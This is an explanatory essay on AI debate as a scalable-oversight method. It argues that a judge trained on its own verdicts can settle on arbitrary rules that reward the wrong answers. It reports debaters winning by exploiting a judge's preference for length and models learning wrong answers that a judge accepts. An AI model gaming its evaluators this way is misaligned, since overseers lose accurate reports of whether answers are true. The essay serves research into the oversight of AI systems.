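# Self-fulfilling equilibria in AI debate when the judge's verdicts define winning

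## Debate training and the difference between reporting a winner and making one

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue for their answers before a judge, who names a winner, and the verdict becomes the models' training reward. The idea is part of scalable oversight, a line of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

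OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web page that announced the method, describes a small debate between Alice and Bob, who can both see a handwritten 5 that the judge, an image classifier, cannot. Alice claims the digit is a 6, Bob claims it is a 5, and they take turns showing the judge one pixel each. Alice picks pixels along the bottom curve to make the digit look like a 6. Bob picks pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. After six pixels, the judge rules for 5 and Bob wins.

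The judge got this one right. The picture showed a 5, and it would still have shown a 5 if the judge had ruled for Alice. Across the experiment, the lying debater won 11.1% of the games, and anyone could see that those verdicts were mistakes by comparing them with the digit. Some ways of training a judge remove that comparison, so a verdict can be checked only against other verdicts.

### The debate game

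*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the full proposal. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, a human in the basic design, reads the whole exchange and decides who wins, following an instruction in ordinary language such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

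"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped there. Alice points out that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice may not switch her answer to Hawaii on her second turn, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. The judge's opinion may swing with every statement, and the debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes it can change the judge's mind. A debate follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters choose their moves well, the result of that line is evidence of what the result for the whole tree would have been.

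The debaters learn by self-play. Copies of one model argue against each other, training reinforces whatever wins the judge's verdict, and the opponent improves as the model does. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, on the theory that a model trained to defend its answers will open with one it can defend.

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version, and the place of the judge in it matters for everything that follows. Write *H* for the judge's decision procedure and *q* for the question. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if

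∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has some statement *x* after which the judge sides with her whatever *y* Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". With polynomially many of them, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, even though the judge runs only in polynomial time. In one of their examples the debaters dispute how many primes there are below some huge number. Bob keeps pointing to the half of the range where Alice's count is off, until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

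In the theorem, the designer chooses an *H* that performs the last test correctly. If the judge tested for some other property, the same debaters, playing just as well, would reach a different count.

### What designers hope for at equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In debate training, a strategy is a model's whole policy, meaning how it behaves across all debates rather than its moves in one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines equilibrium as the point in training when neither debater can improve its expected payoff with a different policy.

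Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example with false results. The sketch requires a debate game in which, at the global equilibrium, both debaters are honest (they give correct answers) because no dishonest answer would earn them more. An honest equilibrium is one in which debaters give true answers when they can and the judge rules for them. Real training would only get close to one, so Buhl and colleagues claim an upper bound on the share of wrong answers and confine the agent to work in which a few wrong answers do little harm. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had hoped for honesty in every equilibrium of the game, provided that lying is harder than refuting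 a lie.

The safety case also depends on the judge, a model that simulates human judgement. The human judgements must have bounded systematic error with respect to reality, and the simulation must have bounded systematic error with respect to the humans. Both requirements compare the judge with a standard other than its own verdicts. Random mistakes should average out over training, whereas the debaters would learn to exploit a consistent bias. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They suggest checking human verdicts against known answers in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledge that good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers.

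### Frozen judges and co-trained judges

A frozen judge's parameters do not change while the debaters train. Irving and colleagues used a frozen digit classifier as the judge, which they had trained beforehand on small random sets of pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the two debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. Irving and colleagues warned against training the judge and the debaters together, arguing that this would assume knowledge of the truth at game time, which debate is supposed to do without.

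Larger experiments have kept the same arrangement. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 on verdicts people had given in earlier debates, then used it as the judge to reward models that debated questions about short stories. The judge saw none of the stories except the quotations the debaters picked. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

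*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studies debate training on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises the solution, and the judge, a weaker frozen model, decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The team samples the judge eight times for each debate. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure what was happening.

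Kenton and colleagues measured a common problem with frozen judges and found that debate partly remedies it. When Alice trained without an opponent, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. When she trained against Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy holding up instead of collapsing. This result also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The digit judge also had fixed weaknesses, and the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9.

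A frozen judge also limits how much the debaters can learn. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-improving systems in general stop learning from a judge once they have learned every distinction it can draw. The natural response is a co-trained judge, which is updated during the same run as the debaters. *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (2020) describes an early example, in which agents argue for and against a claim. Training begins with the judge alone, because the agents' rewards mean little until the judge is competent, and then alternates between the judge and the agents.

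### What a co-trained judge can learn from

To update a judge, developers need to label each debate with the verdict they will treat as correct. These labels can come from at least five sources.

- Outside labels are labels for the right answer that do not depend on the judge's verdicts. An answer key in mathematics is the clearest case. Human rulings are a noisier one, since people can be wrong about who deserved to win, but they are wrong independently of the model that learns from them.

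- The judge's own verdicts can serve as labels. Chu and colleagues describe "self-rewarding" methods in which a model scores several responses, marks the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains on the pair. They reject this for their own judge because it risks reinforcing the judge's biases.

- Majority votes among the judge's samples are a variation on this. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes the version for models that answer questions: sample a group of answers, find the most common one, and reward every sample that matches it. Carried over to a debate judge, a six-to-two vote for Alice would make "Alice" the label, and training would push the next vote towards eight to nil. Whether Alice was right plays no part in the calculation.

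- The verdicts of longer debates can label shorter ones. The judge reads the opening statements and learns to predict what it, or a copy of it, will decide at the end. Arnesen and colleagues do something similar for debaters when they reward each speech with the confidence that the judge is likely to have once the debate is over. More argument ought to mean a better-informed verdict, as it did when the passport problem came up. But the final verdict still comes from the same judge.

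- Game results are the remaining source: the judge learns to predict which debater won. In a debate the winner is whoever the judge named.

Training on any of these except outside labels is self-referential training, because the labels come from the judge's verdicts, those of its copies or later versions, or results that those verdicts decide. The danger is easiest to see in an experiment with a hidden answer key. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models against their own judgements of answers to school mathematics problems, with the models' reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. The size of this gap is little guide to debate, because the experiment had no opponent to expose errors and suppressing the models' reasoning kept their accuracy low. But debate training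 carries the same risk that the judge's own pass rate will look like progress and that only a hidden key will show that accuracy has not improved.

Chu and colleagues concede that training a judge inside its own loop "appears circular", so they require labels that do not depend on the judge's own signals. Their system has a Challenger that writes hard tasks and a Solver that answers them. One set of labels ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's attempt at the same task, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. Another ranks an answer assembled from easier subtasks above the Solver's direct answer. The judge kept improving the system for at least ten rounds, while rival methods declined after two. However, the labels still depend indirectly on the judge, because the Solver is trained on the judge's scores. If the judge gives high scores to an empty flourish, the Solver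 will learn to supply it, and the first set of labels will then train the judge to prefer answers that contain it. The subtask labels are less exposed to this problem because both answers come from the same Solver and differ mainly in how it approached the task.

### Go, and the scorer who cannot be wrong

Game results worked very well as labels in board games, so they may seem the safest of the self-referential labels. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, includes an evaluator that learned from the results of those games to estimate who will win from a given position. Irving and colleagues rely on this precedent when they suggest viewing AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. One copy proposes a move, another answers it, and at the end even a novice can count the score.

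In Go, the evaluator reports a winner that the rules determine, and those rules stay the same however the evaluator changes. Suppose the evaluator gives Black a 90% chance of winning in each of a thousand positions, and Black goes on to win 600 of the games. The results show that the evaluator overestimated Black's chances, and the next round of training will lower its estimates. The evaluator affects how the games are played, since the program uses it to choose moves, but it has no influence on how they are scored.

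Suppose a co-trained judge takes the evaluator's place and its debates are labelled with their results. If the judge gives Alice a 90% chance of winning each of a thousand debates, and its verdicts follow those probabilities, Alice wins about 900. The results match the estimates almost perfectly, but they would match just as well if the judge had been favouring whichever debater spoke first. Any consistent rule may therefore sustain itself under this sort of training.

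This contrast also arises in the philosophy of law. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart discusses the claim that the law is whatever the courts say it is. A supreme court has the last word, and the fact that one of its rulings is mistaken has no consequences within the legal system. Distinguishing a final ruling from an infallible one can therefore seem pedantic.

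Hart answers with the example of a game whose players first keep score without an official. Each applies the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. They then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, so a player's own count no longer affects the result. But the scoring rule does not change, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as best he can. If he records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, whether through an honest mistake or because he is drunk, the run counts, but the ruling is still wrong, and anyone who knows the rule can explain why.

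Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is. People could play it, and might enjoy it if the scorer were consistent enough, but it would be a different game. A cricketer who calls out the score is applying the scoring rule unofficially, while a player of scorer's discretion who does so can only be predicting what the scorer will say. Hart first says that this scorer makes no mistakes, then corrects himself and says that the question of whether he makes any is meaningless, since there is nothing for him to get right.

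Cricket can turn into a game of scorer's discretion, in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. It survives some bad rulings, but if they become frequent, or the scorer repudiates the scoring rule, the players must eventually either stop accepting his rulings or no longer be playing cricket. On Hart's account, courts avoid this because a legal rule has a core of settled meaning and is already in force when each new judge takes office. The rule lasts only as long as most judges of the time adhere to it. In *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Shiner (2011) likewise reads Hart as granting that judges have some discretion but holding that it falls short of scorer's discretion.

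An instruction to reward the most useful true thing is a scoring rule in Hart's sense, so a verdict can be final and still wrong. When the frozen digit judge mistakes a 5 for an 8, for example, the liar keeps the reward. In Hart's other game, scorer's discretion, the verdict itself defines the correct score. The debaters' rewards depend only on the verdict, so they learn to predict the judge in either game, and the difference must lie in what shapes the judge. Outside labels correct a co-trained judge when it departs from the rule. A judge that learns from its own verdicts starts out much like a scorer newly added to a game that already has a rule, because it can read the instruction and has learned from human writing what people mean by "true". After that, its labels cannot correct a departure from the rule if the departure is consistent, so it is unclear which of Hart's two games the judge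 is playing.

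## Why any consistent judging rule can be an equilibrium

Suppose a co-trained judge has settled on some rule for picking winners, and its labels now come from that rule. Neither the debaters nor the judge could earn more reward by abandoning the rule, and this holds for the same reason whether it is the rule the developers wrote down or a completely different one.

### The argument step by step

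A judging rule *f* takes a full transcript (the question, both answers and every statement) and returns a winner. It only has to be consistent, meaning that the same transcript always gets the same winner. "The debater with the true answer wins" and "the debater who spoke first wins" are both consistent rules.

Each debater earns 1 if it wins under *f* and 0 if not. As long as *f* stays the same, the debaters are playing an ordinary zero-sum game, and every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who announces a rule in advance to two better-informed debaters. The judge may announce any rule, and each debater then plays whatever gives it the best chance of winning under that rule.

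The judge earns 1 when its verdict on a transcript *t* matches the label. In self-referential training the label is *f*(*t*), and a judge that follows *f* also rules *f*(*t*). Its reward on every transcript is therefore

1[*f*(*t*) = *f*(*t*)] = 1,

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if it does not. The judge cannot earn more than that. So no player gains by changing its own strategy alone, and the three strategies form an equilibrium.

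This argument relies only on *f* being consistent. The true answer is not part of anyone's payoff. An honest rule also passes the test, so an honest equilibrium exists, but the rewards do not favour it over the others. Changing the payoff changes this. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the real accuracy stopped growing.

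Consistency matters because a judge whose verdicts vary on the same transcript can still improve its score. Suppose an older copy of the judge supplies the labels, and on some transcript it names Alice 70% of the time. A judge with the same 70/30 split matches the label 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a judge that always names Alice matches it 70% of the time. Rewarding matches therefore pushes the judge towards always naming Alice, until its verdict no longer varies.

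Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a close relative of this result. They examined contrast-consistent search, a method for finding out what a language model knows without using any labels. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's internal activations for each. It then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to turn those activations into probabilities *p*(yes) and *p*(no) that each version is true. In place of labels, the training minimises

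[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises hedging. The hope was that few things inside a model besides knowledge would satisfy both.

A probe can track any yes/no property of questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. It outputs *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. A probe that tracks knowledge also gets a loss of zero. The probe's outputs only have to be consistent with each other, as is true of a judge that learns from its own verdicts.

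### When the alphabetically earlier answer wins

Let *f* be "the alphabetically earlier answer wins", and suppose the developers toss a coin to decide which debater defends the true answer and which defends a false one. Asked for the capital of Australia, one debater says Canberra and the other says Sydney, and Canberra wins, which is correct. Asked for the capital of Morocco, they say Rabat and Casablanca, and Casablanca wins, which is wrong.

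Over a thousand such debates, the judge agrees with its labels every time but is right about 500 times if spelling has nothing to do with truth. The judge will look perfect to a developer who tracks only agreement. On yes/no questions, "no" always wins because it comes first alphabetically, so the judge is right exactly as often as the true answer is no.

The result can be worse if the debaters choose their own answers, as they do in the basic design by Irving and colleagues. In the vacation debate, Alice's Alaska beats Bob's Bali alphabetically, without any mention of passports. Bob learns to answer Alabama, Alice learns to answer Aberdeen, and they continue until they reach the alphabetically earliest place name that the judge will accept. Suppose this is Aachen, and the judge gives ties to whoever spoke first. Both debaters then answer Aachen to every question about holidays, and neither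 can gain by switching, since any other answer loses. When the developers assign the sides, one of the two answers is always true, so the judge is right about half the time by luck, but when the debaters choose their own answers, the true one may never come up.

The speeches also stop mattering, because the opening answers settle the winner. A debater that argues well gets no more reward than one that produces nonsense, so training provides no incentive to preserve the ability to argue.

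But an arbitrary rule does not always produce bad verdicts. Heckett and Conitzer describe a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, must each submit four historical examples. The politician could announce a preference for examples from countries with seven-letter names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with economics, but the economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have some that fit.

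The same reasoning works if the judge ranks all possible arguments at random and gives the win to whoever plays the higher-ranked one. If the right side has 10,000 arguments and the wrong side has 100, the wrong side has the top-ranked argument with probability 100/10,100, or 1 in 101. Alphabetical order would work about as well if an argument's spelling is unrelated to the side it supports.

This differs from the race to Aachen because Heckett and Conitzer assume that the facts limit what each side can say. The politician checks every example, and an economist who submits one that does not support his side loses at once. Without the check, the economist with the weaker case could invent as many seven-letter examples as he liked. When the judge is co-trained, the check is part of *f*, so if the judge stopped checking examples, its labels could stop reflecting the check too.

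### Drift and lock-in

If the judge begins to change its rule from *f* to another rule *g*, the result depends on whether the judge's labels change too.

If the labels come from the current judge, they change when it switches from *f* to *g*. Its reward is then 1[*g*(*t*) = *g*(*t*)], which is still 1, so training neither encourages the switch nor reverses it. Small accidental changes, such as those from an unusual batch of debates, can then add up. A judge that started by rewarding true answers could end up rewarding confident ones without ever losing reward.

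If the labels come from an older copy that still follows *f*, or from other judges that do, the expected reward for following *g* is

Pr[*g*(*t*) = *f*(*t*)],

the share of debates in which the two rules give the same verdict. Imagine that the alphabetical judge notices in 10% of debates that the earlier answer is false, and rules against it. Its score falls from 100% to 90%. Training treats the correct verdicts as errors and removes them. Following *f* is now strictly best, and the rule locks in. An honest rule would get the same protection, so taking labels from an older copy is attractive if there is good reason to trust that copy.

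Lock-in applies only to transcripts that occur. Once both debaters always answer Aachen, the judge never has to compare Alaska with Bali, or Aachen with anything else. It could start favoring the better holiday in those comparisons without losing any reward, and a debater that then tried a better answer would win. The alphabetical rule therefore removes the comparisons that would have kept it stable. Random variation in the debaters' answers, or assigning the sides, keeps some of those comparisons coming up.

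Many practical designs would fall between drift and lock-in. For example, developers might use an older copy of the judge for labels and replace that copy with the current judge every thousand updates. Between replacements, the judge is trained to follow the older copy's rule, but each replacement makes any copying errors part of the new standard. If 1% of the remaining original verdicts changed at each replacement and none ever changed back, the judge would agree with the original on only about 60% of transcripts after 50 replacements.

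Indifference also assumes that the judge is rewarded only for agreement. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a system where this assumption did not hold, in which one model both produced answers and graded them. Naive training made it pass almost everything, while its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points. A debate judge cannot pass everyone, because one debater's win is the other's loss, but it can still declare the first speaker the winner every time.

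### Labels from longer debates

Training a judge to predict the verdicts of longer debates looks like a way out. Let *V*ₙ(*t*) be the probability the judge gives to an Alice win after *n* statements. Training moves this estimate towards the one the judge will give after the next statement *s*, so it settles where

*V*ₙ(*t*) = E[*V*ₙ₊₁(*t*, *s*)],

with E standing for the average over the statements that might come next. Any constant satisfies this equation. If the judge gives Alice 70% after two statements, 70% after ten and 70% after a hundred, every prediction is exactly right, whatever the question and whatever anyone said.

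This is a form of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to relate the value of a position to the value of the positions that follow it, plus any reward collected on the way. Here there is no such reward. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) gives the smallest possible case, a system with one state that it never leaves. The equation is then *J*(*s*) = *J*(*s*), and every real number solves it.

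The solutions need not be constants. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) has an example with no cost at any stage and infinitely many solutions that vary with the state. In a debate, any feature that the opening answers fix permanently can define such a solution. A judge that decides by the alphabetical order of the opening answers names the same winner after two statements as after two hundred, so its early verdicts perfectly predict its later ones.

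For one class of decision problems, *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves that the Bellman equation has the right answer as its only solution in only two cases, when the equation discounts the future or when the values at certain end states are set correctly from the start. Discounting alone would not help a debate judge. If each estimate must equal 0.99 times the next one and nothing else enters the equation, the only constant solution is zero, which gives no information about the question.

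Fixing the end point does help. Suppose someone with an answer key grades the last step, so that the final value is 1 if Alice's answer is true and 0 if it is false. The equation then determines the value at each earlier statement, back to the opening. The debate about counting primes and a game of Go both end with an outside check of this kind. Only the last step needs an outside grade, but without it, longer debates just pass the judge's opinion back to earlier statements.

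An arbitrary rule can also pass one of the usual checks on whether debate is working. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate, because it is a bad sign if the opinion still swings with every statement at the end. The judge that always says 70% passes this check because its opinion never changes.

### Swapping true and false

Unlike arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order, some rival rules have the same structure as honest judging but swap the words "yes" and "no". If the question is whether Rabat is the capital of Morocco, both debaters in the honest equilibrium answer "yes" when they can, and the judge rules for a debater who says "yes" over one who says "no". If we swap the two words in everything the debaters say and in every rule the judge applies, the debaters answer "no" when they can, and the judge rules for "no". Each debate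 in the original game has a mirror image in which the same player wins, so both debaters and the judge receive the same payoffs as before.

No criterion based on payoffs alone can therefore select the honest equilibrium over its mirror image. The two tie on total reward, on how much a player loses by deviating, and on how well they survive occasional mistakes.

This symmetry requires that for every move one side can make, the other side has a matching move that is just as easy. Unsupported assertions meet this condition, since saying "no" is as easy as saying "yes". But a debater who must quote from a story cannot quote a passage that is not in it, and a debater who reveals pixels cannot reveal one that is not in the picture. In such debates, the side defending the true answer may have moves that the other side lacks.

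Similar results exist for schemes that pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) points out that the reporters can agree to swap the names of what they saw, and that a scheme with no prior information about what they are likely to see cannot prevent this. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) shows that no non-trivial scheme without such information makes truth-telling the single best equilibrium. At most, it can make truth-telling pay better than everything except these swaps. This would be useful because it would rule out equilibria in which everyone reports the same thing whatever they saw, which *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016)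 notes are possible under an older scheme.

Machine learning without labels has the same limit. A classifier trained without labels may separate the cats from the dogs, but nothing in its training determines which group is called "cats". *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) describes this as learning the true classes only "up to permutation", meaning that their names may be swapped. Contrast-consistent search has this problem too, so its probe was checked against labelled answers and reversed if it was right less than half the time. This one bit of outside information was enough to tell "yes" from "no", but it could not have fixed a probe that was tracking something other than whether an answer was correct.

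Payoffs can favour truth when the judge has something at stake beyond its own verdict. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a judge who hears from an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. It proves that the judge does best in any equilibrium where the expert reports the facts truthfully. A co-trained judge rewarded for matching its own labels has no such stake.

### Choosing a judge as choosing what counts as true

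Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, provide definitions that make the point exact. A Proposer suggests a label for a question *x*, a Responder argues against it, and a verifier *v*, which plays the part of the judge, reads their arguments and returns a label. With one argument *p* from the Proposer and one reply *r*, a label *y* is defensible if

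∃*p* ∀*r* *v*(*x*, *p*, *r*) = *y*,

that is, if some argument makes the verifier return *y* whatever the reply. A verifier is valid if every question has exactly one defensible label. The function that assigns each question its defensible label is the hypothesis that the verifier validates.

Each valid verifier therefore validates exactly one hypothesis. Several verifiers may validate the same one, since they can differ over arguments that a good player would never use. Validity does not depend on whether the hypothesis is correct. The alphabetical judge, which always answers "no" to a yes/no question, is a valid verifier for the hypothesis that the answer to every such question is no. Reversing all of a valid verifier's verdicts gives another valid verifier, which validates the opposite hypothesis.

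In Lechner and colleagues' model, a true verifier exists from the outset, the true hypothesis is the one it validates, and the debaters have to learn the verifier from its verdicts. Earlier work mostly assumed that the debaters already knew the judge. The model counts the Proposer's losses and mistakes separately. The Proposer suffers a loss when the verdict differs from the label it proposed, and makes a mistake when that label differs from the true one. If the debaters know the true verifier and play perfectly, the Proposer has no losses and makes no mistakes.

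Suppose training replaces the true verifier with another valid one. Debaters who play perfectly against the new verifier still suffer no losses, but they make a mistake on every question where the two hypotheses differ. The losses cannot reveal these mistakes, because the new verifier decides what counts as a loss. So if training can settle on any valid verifier, any hypothesis can end up being treated as the truth.

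Even when the judge is fixed and sound, the Proposer can make many mistakes while losing few rounds. One of Lechner and colleagues' examples has a single question, for which the Proposer has a strong argument and a weak one. The strong argument always leads the verifier to the true label. After the weak argument, the verifier returns whatever label the Responder names. Suppose the Proposer starts with the false label and the weak argument, and the Responder just repeats the Proposer's label. The Proposer wins, has no reason to change, and is wrong in every later round. This happens with probability 1/4, so on average at least a quarter of all rounds end in mistakes, while the expected number of losses is at most 1.5 however long the game lasts. If the Responder always contests the label instead, the expected number of mistakes is also at most 1.5.

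The Responder in that example loses rounds it could win, so the pair are not at an equilibrium. The example shows how much the link between verdicts and truth depends on the opponent, even when the judge is good. Lechner and colleagues also find that a few mistaken verdicts can cause many more mistaken answers.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows that these equilibria exist, but not that training would reach all of them or that they are equally likely. With only 20 possible transcripts, there are 2²⁰ consistent rules, or about a million, almost all of which make no sense. Some rules for real debates would be too complicated for a neural network to represent. Training starts from a particular model and moves in small steps, so we can learn little about where it will end up by counting the rules.

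Farquhar and colleagues say the same about their theorem, noting that the probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training method. In their experiments with movie reviews, contrast-consistent search did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance, and many probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Others did not, although the runs differed only in the probe's random starting values. The loss function was the same throughout and favored neither feature. The outcome depended on how prominent each feature was in the data and where the probe started.

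Evidence also suggests that self-referential methods can end up close to the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) counts debate among several methods that have matched training on correct labels without using any labels for the task. It attributes this to the pretrained model, which already favours some sets of answers over others because of the text it learned from. On this account, the complete process still relies on outside information from the pretraining text. It is less certain how long the advantage lasts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a run with majority-vote labels in which reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the measured reward kept rising.

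The argument leaves out four ways truth could affect the game. First, a judge that has learned from human writing may begin close to honest judging and have no incentive to move away from it. Second, a false answer could take more effort to defend than a true one, or have fewer good arguments available. Third, outside labels could make the judge's payoff depend directly on the right answer. Fourth, judges that supply one another's labels could each have information about the question that the others lack, and the facts could be the easiest thing for them to agree on.

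## Lewis's theory of conventions applied to judges and debaters

Philosophers call a rule a convention when people follow it because they expect others to, and a different rule would have served as well. David Lewis gave the standard account in *Convention* (1969) while trying to solve a puzzle about language. Meanings look like matters of agreement, since any word could have meant something else, but nobody could have made the first agreement without already having words. W. V. Quine argued that talk of conventions of language therefore explains nothing. Lewis replied that people can have a convention without ever agreeing to one.

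### What makes a rule a convention

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system once cut off every local call after three minutes. To restore the connection, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. Lewis points out that the person called could have done it, or the older of the two, or whoever came first alphabetically. Any of these rules could have become the convention if enough people had started following it.

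Lewis calls this sort of situation a coordination problem. Each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, their interests mostly coincide, and at least two combinations of choices are stable. A combination is stable if no change in any one person's choice would make anyone better off, and each person strictly prefers his own choice given what the others do. A regularity in behaviour in such situations is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that the others do.

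When people have followed a convention before, they expect each other to follow it again, and that expectation gives each of them a reason to do so. A convention can therefore last even when it is bad for everyone. Lewis uses Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay with the hunt but will lose it if one man leaves to chase a rabbit. Once they all routinely catch rabbits, each is right to continue, because a man who hunts stags alone catches nothing.

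Outside incentives may not be enough to break a convention. The police punish Americans who drive on the left, but Lewis says that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, despite the police. Similarly, a few outside labels among many self-referential ones could have little effect on a judge.

### Two states, two signals, two acts

Lewis explained meaning with a small game. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes its modern form. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals, neither of which means anything at the start. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1, and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong.

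Each player has four possible strategies. If the two states are equally likely, both players can expect these payoffs:

| Sender's strategy | Receiver matches act to signal | Receiver reverses them | Receiver always chooses act 1 | Receiver always chooses act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches signal to state | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverses them | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always sends signal 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
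| Always sends signal 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lewis calls the two cells with a payoff of 1 signalling systems. Signal 1 means state 1 in one of them and state 2 in the other, and both work perfectly. A player who deviates from either gets a lower payoff.

The four cells in the bottom right corner are also equilibria. The sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call these pooling equilibria because the sender treats different states alike. The players lose less by pooling when one state is much more common. If state 2 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who always chooses act 2 is right 90% of the time.

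For a debate about a yes/no question, the state is the true answer, the sender is a debater, and the receiver is the judge. In Lewis's game, whether an act is right depends on the state, so the players earn twice as much from a signalling system as from pooling. A judge in self-referential training, however, can earn its full reward in every cell of the table, so it loses nothing by ignoring what the debaters say.

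### Truthfulness, trust and three ways to miss English

In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis extended his convention of language to listeners. He treats a language as a function that gives each sentence a meaning. A population uses a language through a convention of "truthfulness and trust" in it (quoted in *Lewis on languages and language*, 2009). Truthful speakers try to say only what is true in the language, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, trusting listeners believe whatever the sentences they hear mean in it. In *Language Use Without Trust*, Schwarz notes that the 1969 version required only truthfulness and wonders whether Lewis had a good reason for the change.

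The addition is useful for debate training because it distinguishes the language in which the judge's verdicts are true from the language in which developers believe them. When the judge rules that the answer is no, developers read the ruling as English, but self-referential training can keep the judge truthful in some other language, where the same ruling could mean something different.

Under a relabelled convention, such as one that swaps "yes" and "no", developers who take the verdicts at face value get every answer wrong until they check a verdict against a known answer. They can then reverse each verdict without losing any information. Correcting the verdicts is harder if the swap varies by subject. A judge that might swap the words in any of ten subjects could be using any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, languages. Developers would need a known answer from each subject and a way to tell where one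 subject ends and the next begins.

Under an uninformative convention, the judge gives the same verdict in every debate, for example by always naming the first speaker. This is the judge's version of pooling. Developers can detect it fairly easily by replaying each debate with the speaking order swapped, because the judge will then favour the opposite answer every time.

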